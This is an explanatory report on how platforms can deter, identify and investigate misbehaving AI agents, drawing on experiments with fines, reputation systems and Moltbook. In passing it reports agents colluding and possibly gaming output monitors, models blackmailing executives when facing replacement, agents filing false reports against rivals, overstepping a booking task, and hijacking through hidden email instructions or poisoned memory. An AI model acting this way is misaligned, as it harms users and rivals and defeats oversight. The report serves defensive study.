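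A rough calculation shows why the fines could work. In the market that Lin and colleagues used, the price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity, and each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. A firm then earns about 1,444 a round if both compete, and 1,800 if each has a monopoly on the product it makes more cheaply. Dividing the market therefore gains each firm about 356 a round, which has to be worth the risk of a fine:

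| Fine | Amount on a profit of 1,800 | Chance of a fine at which collusion stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 630 | 56% |
| 75% | 1,350 | 26% |
| 100% | 1,800 | 20% |

The program checked output in every round, so a firm that kept dividing the market probably faced a greater risk of being caught than the 20% or 26% that the higher fines required. In the town, by contrast, two-thirds of crimes went unreported even when reporting was easy.

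The fines did not deter every violation. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement. Many agents evidently divided the market first and changed their behavior after a warning or a fine.

It is less clear that the fines changed the agents' behaviour. In every round, the notices included advice to diversify across products. None of the three sets of rules included the notices without the fines, so the repeated advice may have caused part of the change. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also measured collusion with the same kind of output figures that the program monitored, so agents may have learned to pass the program's checks without competing much harder. Like the researchers who built the town, they were testing a system they had designed, and they chose its settings in pilot runs.

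### Why the results may differ

A penalty may change what an agent does if the agent knows about it and it reduces something the agent was instructed to pursue, though neither team tested this explanation directly. Both conditions held in the market, where the agents were pursuing profit, the fines reduced that profit, and they could see the fines in their prompt. In the town, Anchor could read about its penalties, but they reduced its Influence, while the goal in its profile was conflict.

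Other differences could explain the results. The market detected violations automatically, and the two experiments used different models. A better test would give one agent the same instructions throughout and change only what the penalty takes away.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) come closer to such a test. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order that an uncertified one would fill for $2,800. Breaking the rule saved the company $2,400. In some versions, the prompt also described a fine, which would add to the costs the agent had been told to keep down.

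Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the requirement was phrased as a command with no mention of a fine. Compliance fell to 34% when the prompt also included an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, and returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. These changes are consistent with the financial incentives. Not complying saved $2,400, so a $2,400 fine could at most cancel the saving, while a $7,200 fine would on average exceed it once the chance of an audit was above one in three.

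These results support the explanation, but a penalty that is too small can be worse than none. In 2000, the economists Gneezy and Rustichini reported a similar effect at a daycare centre, where more parents came late after it introduced a fine for late collection. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A small fine may likewise make an absolute rule look like an optional cost to an agent whose task is to save money.

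Compliance with the command also fell in Gemma 4 31B, from 100% to 48%, but five of the twelve models complied every time, with or without the small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so small differences between models mean little. A platform usually doesn't know which model is behind an agent, so it cannot assume that a stated penalty will have the same effect on every agent.

News of enforcement had a stronger effect on some models. When the prompt described the regulation neutrally and the fine as small and unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. Adding that a similar company had been fined raised this to 92%. But a user could undo most of the rule's influence by citing a tight deadline. With the same neutral wording and small, unlikely fine, this reduced compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. No agent in this experiment paid a fine or remembered a previous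 one, so Okamoto and colleagues measured how agents respond to a description of a penalty, not to punishment itself.

### Threats in prompts and punishment between agents

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that neither threats nor offers of large tips meaningfully changed the overall accuracy of five models on difficult science and engineering questions. *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* tested the belief, held by some users, that threatening a model makes it perform better. The researchers threatened to punch the model, report it to a personnel department, or shut it down and replace it. They wrote the shutdown threat as an email, and some models did worse because they replied to the email instead of answering the question.

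This experiment tells us little about rule-following, because a threat can't help a model answer a physics question that is beyond its ability, whereas a model usually is able to follow a rule. The threats were also empty, and the models are now old. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that severe language in a warning will improve an agent's conduct.

A threat can make an agent behave worse. The LessWrong forum post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* describes simulated companies in which models blackmailed executives and leaked documents when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's.

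In other experiments, agents could punish each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each in every round of a public-goods game. In each round, agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that allowed neither. They could also put tokens into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven shared one pot, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed (1.6/7), so a selfish agent would contribute nothing. An agent could spend one token to punish another, which would lose three.

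Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model, chose the group with sanctions more than 99% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, chose it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average. One of o1-mini's explanations was that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so it should contribute nothing.

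The cooperative models hardly punished anyone, so sanctions may not explain their cooperation. GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions in 98% of rounds and used rewards almost exclusively, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Models already inclined to cooperate may have been more likely to choose that group. The experiment is more informative about avoidance, since several of the reasoning models often stayed out of the group that could punish them. Operators can also avoid penalties by moving their agents to a more lenient platform.

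Newer experiments also give little support to punishment between agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied a similar game with open-weight Qwen 2.5 models. People usually contribute less in later rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that the models do not revise their beliefs about other players during a game. If so, they may not learn much from being punished either.

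Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, created a market of 18 agents told to care only about their own gain. An agent could accept goods from a trading partner and deliver nothing in return. The most successful of the eight arrangements they tried was a mediator that carried out both sides of a trade, so that neither agent could cheat. It did better than letting agents pay to punish cheats. The researchers then improved hostile agents' prompts over six rounds, and the most effective attack reduced honest agents' gains by only 13.3%.

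However, Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a simulation, *Law in Silico*, in which agents committed fewer crimes in single decisions when they believed the punishment was more severe. This finding is compatible with the results for purchasing assistants, because in both cases the agent read about a penalty and then made one choice. It does not show that an agent learns from being punished.

### Containing the agent and deterring the people behind it

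Penalties can influence some agents, but a platform rarely knows which ones. It usually cannot see the operator's instructions, and a user can change an agent's priorities with one sentence about a deadline. The platform should therefore rely on containment to control agents, and use penalties mainly to influence the people who configure and instruct them.

An assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist. A penalty could have changed what the assistant did only if it had information beforehand that it might lose something relevant to its task, such as its user's own place. The booking software could instead have checked whether the account requesting a cancellation owned the booking. That check would have worked whatever the assistant's instructions were, with almost no inconvenience to honest customers.

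A platform can refuse an action only if its software can recognise it as a violation. Software can detect an attempt to cancel someone else's booking, but it cannot reliably detect a misleading product review. When software can't reliably detect a violation, the platform can limit how often an agent posts, or suspend it after a moderator has examined the case. Johnson points out that rate limits also slow down misconduct, which otherwise takes software very little time.

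The experiments suggest that a refusal should state the rule as a command and explain how to comply, because several models treated neutrally worded rules as optional. The platform should repeat this information whenever it is relevant, since the agent may not remember an earlier notice. Johnson also proposes a status page where agents and operators can check which sanctions apply to them.

Small penalties are better left out of these messages. Okamoto and colleagues recommend omitting the size of fines from the instructions given to models that treat fines as a business expense. This is hard to reconcile with an enforcement ladder, which a platform has to publish so that operators know what to expect. A reasonable compromise is to publish the whole ladder for operators but give an agent that breaks a rule only the refusal and the instruction.

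Financial penalties can still change what an agent does in some cases. If a shop knows that purchasing agents usually try to minimise costs, it could add a charge to any order that evades a purchase limit and state the charge before the agent pays. The charge would have to exceed the gain from evading the limit, or agents would pay it and keep evading.

An operator can change an agent's behaviour more than any penalty on the agent can. Whoever wrote Anchor's profile could probably have prevented most of the town's crime by deleting the instruction to seek conflict. Penalising that person would give them a reason to delete it. But none of these experiments penalised an operator, so the case for deterring operators rests on the mixed evidence from human businesses. The platform should keep the agent contained until somebody has changed its instructions, model or tools, because an operator could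 pay a fine and leave the agent unchanged.

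## Tying an agent to an identity that a ban can reach

A platform can contain an agent only while it can recognise that agent, but an operator can often replace a banned agent within minutes. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, an agent registered with one automated request, and its owner then confirmed it by email and a post on X. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, found no limit on the rate of registrations, so anyone could have created millions of agents with a short program, and an operator could have replaced a banned agent with almost no effort.

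### Cheap pseudonyms and distrust of newcomers

Early internet forums and auction sites had the same weakness. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a community whose members can change their names freely. In each round, members meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a newcomer from a cheat returning under a new name.

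If names were permanent, members could refuse to cooperate with anyone who had just cheated, and nearly everyone would behave. This strategy fails when members can change names freely, because a cheater can return under a new name and be welcomed. The whole community could instead stop cooperating whenever anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Established members cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to cooperate anyway until they have a record of their own. Cheating under an established name then stops being worthwhile, because the cheat would have to go through this again under a new name. On eBay, for example, sellers might hold back goods until a new buyer's cheque cleared, but send them to an established buyer at once.

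Honest newcomers pay these dues too. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does much better. If a fraction α of the members leaves and is replaced in each round, the average payoff can be at most about

1 − α / (2 − α)

where 1 means full cooperation. If members stay for 100 rounds on average (α = 0.01), distrust costs the community about 0.5% of what it could have earned. The loss rises to 5% if they stay for ten rounds and 14% if they stay for four. Distrust is therefore most expensive where members come and go quickly, as agents do. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed Moltbook for 40 days and found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had fallen silent more than two days before the end.

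### One operator posing as many

An operator can also hold many identities at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked whether members of a computer network could detect this without an authority that vouches for identities. If they test each newcomer with a puzzle that takes a computer some time to solve, an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. If they don't test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and create as many identities as it likes. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails, because an attacker with enough false identities can use them to vouch for any number of others.

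A platform is better placed than Douceur's networks because it is a central authority that decides who gets an account. It still needs evidence of who is behind each account, which puzzles do not provide. Moltbook began setting mathematical puzzles for new posts in late February 2026, and the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% the week before to 15.6% the week after. The site relaxed other rules on the same day, so the puzzles may not have caused the rise, but they did not prevent it.

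Sybil attacks can also corrupt enforcement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that they threaten any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. If a platform suspends an account after ten complaints, an operator with ten accounts can get a competitor suspended.

### What a ban costs the operator

An operator that can return under a new name loses only what the return costs:

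effective penalty = cost of a new identity + income lost on probation

Probation is a period in which a new account has limited access and therefore earns less. Suppose one platform sells access keys for $5 and has no probation. Another requires a $500 deposit, which it keeps if it bans the operator, and puts new accounts on probation for 30 days, which costs an operator $20 a day in lost earnings. The last column of the table shows how much an operator must gain from each violation to profit, if the platform detects 30% of violations and bans on the first detection.

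| Entry rule | New identity | Lost on probation | Effective penalty | Gain per violation above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 key, no probation | $5 | $0 | $5 | $1.50 |
| $5 key, 30 days' probation | $5 | $600 | $605 | $181.50 |
| $500 deposit, no probation | $500 | $0 | $500 | $150 |
| $500 deposit, 30 days' probation | $500 | $600 | $1,100 | $330 |

The operator in the earlier enforcement ladder example gained 100 from each violation and stopped only when it risked losing access worth 5,000. If it can buy a new key for 5, it can abandon the account after each warning and never pay the fine of 200, so it has no reason to stop.

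Probation costs every honest newcomer the $600, whereas an honest operator eventually gets the $500 deposit back and loses only the use of the money, perhaps $25 a year at 5% interest. This is a reason for a platform to rely mainly on deposits, although some honest operators do not have $500 to spare. The platform also has to hold the deposit for some time after an account closes, or an operator could withdraw it after a warning and use it to open the next account.

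If probation only means waiting 30 days, operators can avoid most of its burden by opening spare accounts in advance and leaving them idle while the main one earns money. When the platform bans the main account, a spare has already finished probation. A platform can make this harder by ending probation after a certain amount of good conduct instead of a number of days, though an operator could automate the good conduct too.

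From February 8, Moltbook put new agents on a short probation, limiting them in their first 24 hours to three posts, 20 comments and one new community. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that average first-day actions per agent fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0, and attribute the fall to the limits, which probably explain only part of it. Posts hardly changed, while other actions, mostly comments, fell from about 29 per agent to less than one, far below the 20 comments allowed. Around the same time, the whole site shifted from commenting to mass-produced posts, so the agents that joined after the limits began may have differed from earlier newcomers.

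### Why the identity must belong to the operator

These penalties deter an operator only if they attach to something it cannot easily copy, and agents are easy to copy. On Moltbook, operators shape their agents by writing text files that set out beliefs, personality and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an operator can write these files to promote spam or manipulation. If the platform bans the agent, the operator still has the files and can use them to set up another.

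In January 2026, Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone and counted 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The figure is often repeated, and Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that these owners controlled the platform's agents.

The arithmetic is right, but the figure probably overstates how many agents a typical owner ran. Agents could register before anyone claimed them, so many of the 1.5 million may have had no owner on record. Most also seem to have done nothing in public, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found only about 121,000 agents that had posted or commented by March 9. A few people running registration programs could alone have raised the average.

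Zerhoudi and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Of the 106,916 X accounts they found linked to agents' profiles, all but eight controlled exactly one agent. They concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, meaning large groups of accounts under one person's control. But 71.1% of the X accounts had neither a picture of their own nor a description, and the median account had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments in his data, and concluded that a single person ran all four.

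Nobody knows how many people were behind Moltbook's agents, but banning one agent would have been a weak penalty whichever count is closer to the truth. An owner with 88 agents would still have 87, and an owner with a separate X account for each agent could open another. The ban has to reach the operator, and the platform has to identify the operator by something harder to replace than an empty social media profile.

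### Ways to identify an operator

The simplest method is to ask agents to identify themselves. Web browsers already send a line of text naming the browser with each request, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes similar labels for an agent's name and version, the user it represents and its purpose. Labels are very easy to add and help a platform apply the right rules to honest agents. However, they cannot verify an agent's identity, because any program can send any label. Banning a label could also punish the wrong party, since a spammer can copy the label of a well-behaved agent.

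Signed requests prevent this kind of impersonation. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the platform checks the signature with the published one. Web Bot Auth, the leading effort to standardise this, is partly in use. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, announced a system for recognising signed agents in August 2025, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). The standard is unfinished, and *terms.txt* (2026) lists a September 2026 draft for the signatures and a June draft for a registry.

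A signature proves that a request came from somebody who holds a particular key, but does not reveal who that is. An operator can make a new pair of keys in a second for free, so banning a key alone hardly penalises the operator. Thieves can also use stolen keys. The database that Wiz found open contained the access keys of every agent on Moltbook, and anyone who copied one could have posted as that agent and got its owner banned. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that current agent protocols can establish that somebody technically authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it.

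For a ban to reach an agent's operator, the platform has to verify who the operator is. It can ask for an email address, a phone number, a payment card, a company registration or a government identity document, listed roughly from easiest to hardest to replace. Moltbook used email and X accounts, which explains why it is hard to tell from its records how many people were involved. Stronger checks cost more to run, drive some people away and leave the platform with sensitive data that it may leak, as Moltbook did when it exposed 35,000 email addresses. A determined operator can still borrow a relative's identity or set up another company.

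Deposits work even if the platform never learns the operator's name, because the operator has money at stake. Requiring a deposit for each agent also makes Sybil attacks expensive, since a fleet of 88 agents at $500 each would need $44,000. Friedman and Resnick mention forfeitable bonds only briefly and prefer entry fees, which need no central authority to decide who has misbehaved. A platform already makes such decisions, but it should not profit from them, so forfeited deposits would be better spent compensating victims or given to charity. As of late 2026, no large platform appears to require deposits from agents' operators. Such deposits differ from capital held in an agent's own name, which would make the agent itself answerable.

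Governments could run a public register of agents. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, compares this to company registration, which gives anyone with a claim a name and an address to send legal papers to. She argues that if the law makes users or developers liable for what agents do, it should also require every agent to be publicly linked to an accountable person or business. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, much as employers have to check that a new employee is allowed to work. Revoking the registration would work as an "off-switch", because nobody could lawfully do business with the agent.

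This would give a ban far greater reach than any single platform can. It would also make mistakes far more damaging, since an operator wrongly struck off would lose its business everywhere at once. Hadfield accepts that companies could build private registers, but these can govern only their own members, which excludes any stranger an agent has harmed. In March 2026, Meta acquired Moltbook, which may be the best-known private register. The Decoder quotes a Meta executive, Vishal Shah, describing "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", but the blank X accounts suggest that agents were only weakly tied to their owners.

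*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes a more elaborate register called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. It would record each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company, and software would check the agent's legal authority whenever it acted. Withdrawing that authority would stop the agent. AULA is still a design, and open questions include who would govern the register and whether the system would work. Hadfield found no registration scheme specifically for AI in the United States, although China has registers for algorithms and chatbots. Even with a working public register, people could evade a ban by forming a new company wherever that is cheap.

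Finally, a platform can look for links between accounts that are presented as separate, such as a shared payment card, network address or pattern of activity. App stores already do this with developer accounts. Linking doesn't need the operator's cooperation, so it is the only one of these methods that works against someone who is hiding. However, it can't prove who the operator is, and it can be wrong.

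Two or more of the four accounts Li describes commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds, and almost all their activity took place on February 5. This is strong evidence of coordination, but the accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, which Li acknowledges could mean several operators. Timing can also mislead when agents run on the same software. Most agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, and from February 5 the site instructed them to check in every 30 minutes, so unrelated agents could easily have been active at the same moments. A platform should treat a suspected link as a reason to slow the accounts down and ask questions, and ban them together only if it finds firmer evidence, such as a shared payment card.

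### Anonymity, small operators and open-weight models

The more firmly a platform identifies operators, the more it endangers people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support forums for people with AIDS, who may suffer if their neighbours or employers find out. A dissident might likewise use an agent to publish under a false name. Véliz, in *Online Masquerade*, recommends pseudonyms as a middle way between full anonymity and full identification. She wants valuable speech to have no repercussions and abuse to have appropriate ones, and neither extreme achieves both.

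A banned person can return under a new pseudonym unless each person can obtain only one. Friedman and Resnick describe how to use blind signatures to issue such pseudonyms without revealing who holds them. In their analogy, the applicant writes a pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. An intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside. The applicant can then show the platform the certified pseudonym without the platform learning their name or the intermediary learning which pseudonym is theirs.

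Encryption can do the same electronically, and interest in the idea has revived. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for every program that connects to a website. It cites a design for anonymous credentials that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published in June 2026. The method still depends on an intermediary that can recognise the same person twice. If somebody uses a new pseudonym immediately, the intermediary may also guess from the timing whose it is. Because nobody can replace such a pseudonym, a lifetime ban really would last for life. A platform that adopts these pseudonyms should therefore ban for life much less readily than one where operators can start again.

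A $500 deposit is trivial for a travel company but could stop a hobbyist from running an agent at all. Friedman and Resnick show that no single fee solves this if people's wealth differs enough, because a fee large enough to deter the rich excludes the poor. Probation adjusts better to an operator's income, since an operator that would otherwise earn $2,000 a day loses $60,000 in 30 days. The platform could let operators choose a longer probation instead of a deposit. For an operator that would earn $20 a day, 55 days of probation costs as much as the $1,100 in the example. The platform could also let any agent read pages or make a few posts a day for free, and ask for a deposit only when the operator wants to do more.

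Open-weight models are a problem mainly for schemes that depend on the developer, who cannot vouch for whoever runs a downloaded copy. A platform can still require a signature and a verified operator, whatever model an agent runs on. Some agents may have no operator left to verify. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running after its owner dies. It compares this to maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship when the owner is out of reach. A platform can more simply suspend any agent whose operator does not reply within a set time.

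These rules apply only to agents the platform knows about. An agent that works through a person's ordinary account looks like that person, and every deposit or check the platform imposes on declared agents gives operators a reason not to declare theirs. The platform could make all visitors prove that they are human, but that would burden everyone because of the misconduct of a few operators. It would do better to reward operators who declare their agents, for example with higher limits and faster dispute resolution, and to treat hiding an agent as a violation in its own right.

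## Finding out what happened and what caused it

A platform may know which operator runs an agent without knowing why the agent broke a rule. The operator may have told the agent to send 400 unwanted advertisements, or the agent may have followed instructions that a stranger planted on a web page. The platform's records could look the same in both cases, but a penalty would deter an operator who ordered the advertisements and only harm one whose agent was tricked.

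To investigate, the platform first secures the logs, then confirms that the agent broke a rule, identifies the cause, estimates the harm, and checks whether other agents with the same model or settings do the same thing. It can suspend a dangerous agent before any of this, whatever the cause turns out to be.

### Securing the logs

The platform's log usually shows what the agent did but seldom what caused it. Finding the cause depends on the agent's instructions, memory and tool settings, which the operator has, and on the model, which the developer has.

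*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imaginary financial firm whose agent begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its prompts, logs and stored documents for tampering, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can test whether somebody corrupted the training data. An outside regulator sees only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it can reach only tentative conclusions. A platform has a better record of the agent's actions but is otherwise in much the same position as the regulator, so it needs the operator's help. It can press for that help by keeping the agent suspended until the operator hands over the records.

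According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the most useful records include the instructions the agent received, the outside text it read, its written reasoning, its actions, the tools it could use and the exact version of the model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the views of 23 experts, also recommends recording every time the agent reads or changes its memory, because an attacker may have tampered with the memory long before the violation.

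Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the shortest-lived records first, and note that software rarely saves the full text the model received when it acted. A developer may also update a model without telling anyone, so a test a week later may run on a different system. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation, while some approved customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. The EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues think this may be too short when an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. A platform should therefore use its first notice to ask the operator to preserve its records, and send the developer the same request.

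An operator facing a ban has a reason to edit its logs before sharing them. Signed records would make editing harder, and the developer's records provide a check. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that even if an operator runs everything else on its own machine, its calls to a commercial model still go through the company that sells the model, which records them against an account. The paper proposes feeding the agent a unique piece of text that the company can trace to that account. This method fails if the operator filters out the text or runs an open-weight model on its own machine.

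### Confirming the violation

When one agent reports another to a platform, the complaint may be false. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated advertisers on a social network, rival chatbots, and fishing companies that shared a lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and half the agents were bad. Some of the bad agents ran on models the researchers had trained on harmful advice and insecure code. Others had prompts telling them to win at all costs, in some versions by abusing the reporting system.

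Nobody had trained the first kind of agent to make false reports, but these agents did so on the social network and among the chatbots, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. When every report led to immediate removal, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. The models seem to have lied when it benefited them. In the fishery, a company that overfishes harms everyone else on the lake, so honest reports served their interests, and the same models reported mostly accurately.

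Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports across 12 settings, which combined the three environments with four kinds of bad agent. In the last column, a score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | What a report leads to | If the report is false | Settings where it ranked first | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
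| Naive | Immediate removal | No consequence | 0 | 0.74 |
| Checked | A small AI model checks it before any removal | No consequence | 2 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | The same check | The reporter is out | 5 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | A check, if the reporters are reliable enough | The reporter's reliability falls | 1 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | The same as RepVote | Reliability falls further with each false report | 4 | 1.77 |

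EscRepVote calculates a reporter's reliability from its v valid and f false reports:

reliability = (2 + v) / (2 + 1 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The 2 and the 1 are a starting assumption, or prior. Every newcomer begins as if it had already made two valid reports and one false one, so its reliability is 2/3, or 0.667. The factor k gives false reports more weight than valid ones, and the sum in brackets gives each false report more weight than the one before.

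With k = 3, an agent that has made four valid reports and two false ones has a reliability of

(2 + 4) / (2 + 1 + 4 + 3 × (1 + 2)) = 6/16 = 0.375

RepVote gives valid and false reports the same weight, so it would rate this agent at 6/9, or 0.667, the same as a newcomer. An agent could keep that rating forever by making two valid reports for every false one. Tripling the weight of false reports without escalation would lower the rating to 6/13, or 0.46.

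Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a running total for the accused, and the mechanism checks the accused once the total reaches 0.667. One report from a newcomer is enough. The agent in the example, with two false reports, would have to report the same target twice to trigger a check. It would need 14 more valid reports to bring its reliability back to 0.667. A third false report would instead reduce its reliability to 0.24, and it would then have to report the same target three times.

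The formula is hard on honest newcomers. One mistaken report cuts a newcomer's reliability to 0.333, and the newcomer then needs six valid reports to recover. But a dishonest operator can restore its rating at once by opening a new account.

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight of them it needed less checking than Checked. Backfire ranked first more often, but only where the prompts encouraged agents to abuse reporting. Among the chatbots with harmful training, it did worse than chance. EscRepVote is the safer choice for a platform that does not know what kind of bad agents it has.

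Real platforms differ from these simulations. Half of the simulated agents were bad, which is probably not true of real platforms, where many agents will be neither consistently good nor consistently bad. Nobody in the simulations tried to trick the AI model that checked the reports. The only penalty was removal, and another AI model decided which agents had really broken the rules. A more expensive model agreed with those verdicts on 81% to 89% of agents. A platform also has its own log, which it should check before penalising anyone whenever the log can settle the complaint.

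### Five possible causes

Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to an agent's design, its circumstances, and errors in how it observes, understands, decides or acts. This helps engineers find a fix. A platform choosing a penalty also needs to know whose conduct lay behind the violation, and for that purpose five causes cover most cases:

| Cause | Typical evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Operator instruction | Prompts or messages that order or approve the act | Compare the operator's logs with the developer's |
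| Careless configuration | A vague goal, no stopping point, or more tools than the task needs | Correct the settings and keep the model |
| Fault in the model | Unrelated operators' agents break the same rule | Keep the settings and change the model |
| Hijacking | A sudden change of task after the agent reads outside text | Run the task again without that text |
| Ordinary malfunction | Scattered errors, duplicates and failed tool calls that benefit nobody | Repair the software and repeat the task |

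An operator's instruction to an agent is easy to prove if the logs survive. Otherwise, the platform has to rely on weaker signs, such as whether the operator profited from the violation, or knew of earlier ones and let them continue.

An agent can misbehave because someone configured it carelessly, even if nobody ordered it to break a rule. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives the examples of an overly broad objective, a faulty stopping condition and badly configured tools, any of which can lead an agent to spam people or overwhelm a service. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made changes that left the machine unusable.

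Even the developer can find it difficult to identify a fault in a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then became excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem. A platform will rarely do better by studying one agent, but it can notice when many operators' agents start breaking the same rule after the same update.

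Hijacking happens when somebody plants text where an agent will read it, such as an email or a web page, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues note that the public reports still do not explain how and why the agent complied.

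The planted text may also sit in an agent's memory for weeks before it has any effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoned shared memory looked like a fault in the model, and warns that operators may retrain the model when they need to quarantine the memory. Asking the agent why it acted may not help, because it can give a fluent answer that leaves out the memory or document that led to the action. Its written reasoning is better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model reached its decision.

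Most of the tests in the table involve running the task again, and one repetition proves little because the same agent can behave differently each time. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one run out of ten on average. If the operator corrects the settings and the next ten runs are clean, the correction may still have done nothing, because the agent would have ten clean runs in a row 35% of the time without it (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

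Misbehavior can also have several causes at once. A hijacking does more damage if the operator has given the agent tools it did not need. In the gym case, the user made an open-ended request, the booking software had a flaw, and the model exploited it without asking. If other models given the same request and tools had asked for permission first, that would suggest a fault in the model. If they had all removed the stranger from the waitlist, the request and the tools would be the more likely cause.

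### Telling malfunction from intent

A platform can often check for malfunction without the operator's help. In Johnson's rules for shared knowledge bases, random errors suggest a malfunction, while a systematic bias suggests intent. Suppose an agent that reviews articles gets 20 of 100 wrong. If the mistakes fall on all kinds of articles, and the agent also sends duplicates and badly formatted votes, it is probably broken. If 18 of the 20 mistakes favour poor articles by the same contributor, a bug is a much less likely explanation.

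Johnson would quarantine the broken agent. Its votes count for less and its contributions go to the back of the review queue, but it receives no strike, so it can return to full participation once somebody repairs it. If the operator has not fixed the agent by a set deadline, the agent moves to the normal enforcement ladder, because reviewing the output of a permanently broken agent wastes everyone's time.

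This is a sensible way to treat honest operators, but a pattern is weaker evidence of intent than Johnson suggests. A careless configuration, a biased model or a hijacking can produce the same 18 mistakes, and some bugs repeat the same error every time, such as one that submits every order twice. A dishonest operator could also add random errors to disguise a bias. A platform should treat a pattern as a reason to ask for the operator's logs, not as proof of intent.

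Johnson also lets an operator start a quarantine by reporting that its agent is faulty. This encourages operators to report faults early, but an operator could also claim a fault every time it expects a strike. The platform could limit this by allowing one strike-free quarantine for each fault and requiring a description of the repair. Because Johnson's simulation never applied his sanctions, nobody knows how often his test would mistake an abusive agent for a broken one.

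### Measuring the harm and finding other affected agents

The platform next has to find out how many people the agent affected, what they lost and whether anyone can reverse the losses. It should also record harm that nearly happened, since an agent that failed to empty an account only because of a network error has the same fault as one that succeeded.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents. In 336 of them an agent built on generative AI took the action, and 81 of those (24%) caused actual harm. The percentage does not measure how dangerous agents are in use, because the registry includes many research demonstrations and flaws that researchers disclosed responsibly. The registry is useful to a platform mainly because it labels the mechanism behind each event, which general incident databases rarely do. An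 investigator can use those labels to find earlier cases of the same failure.

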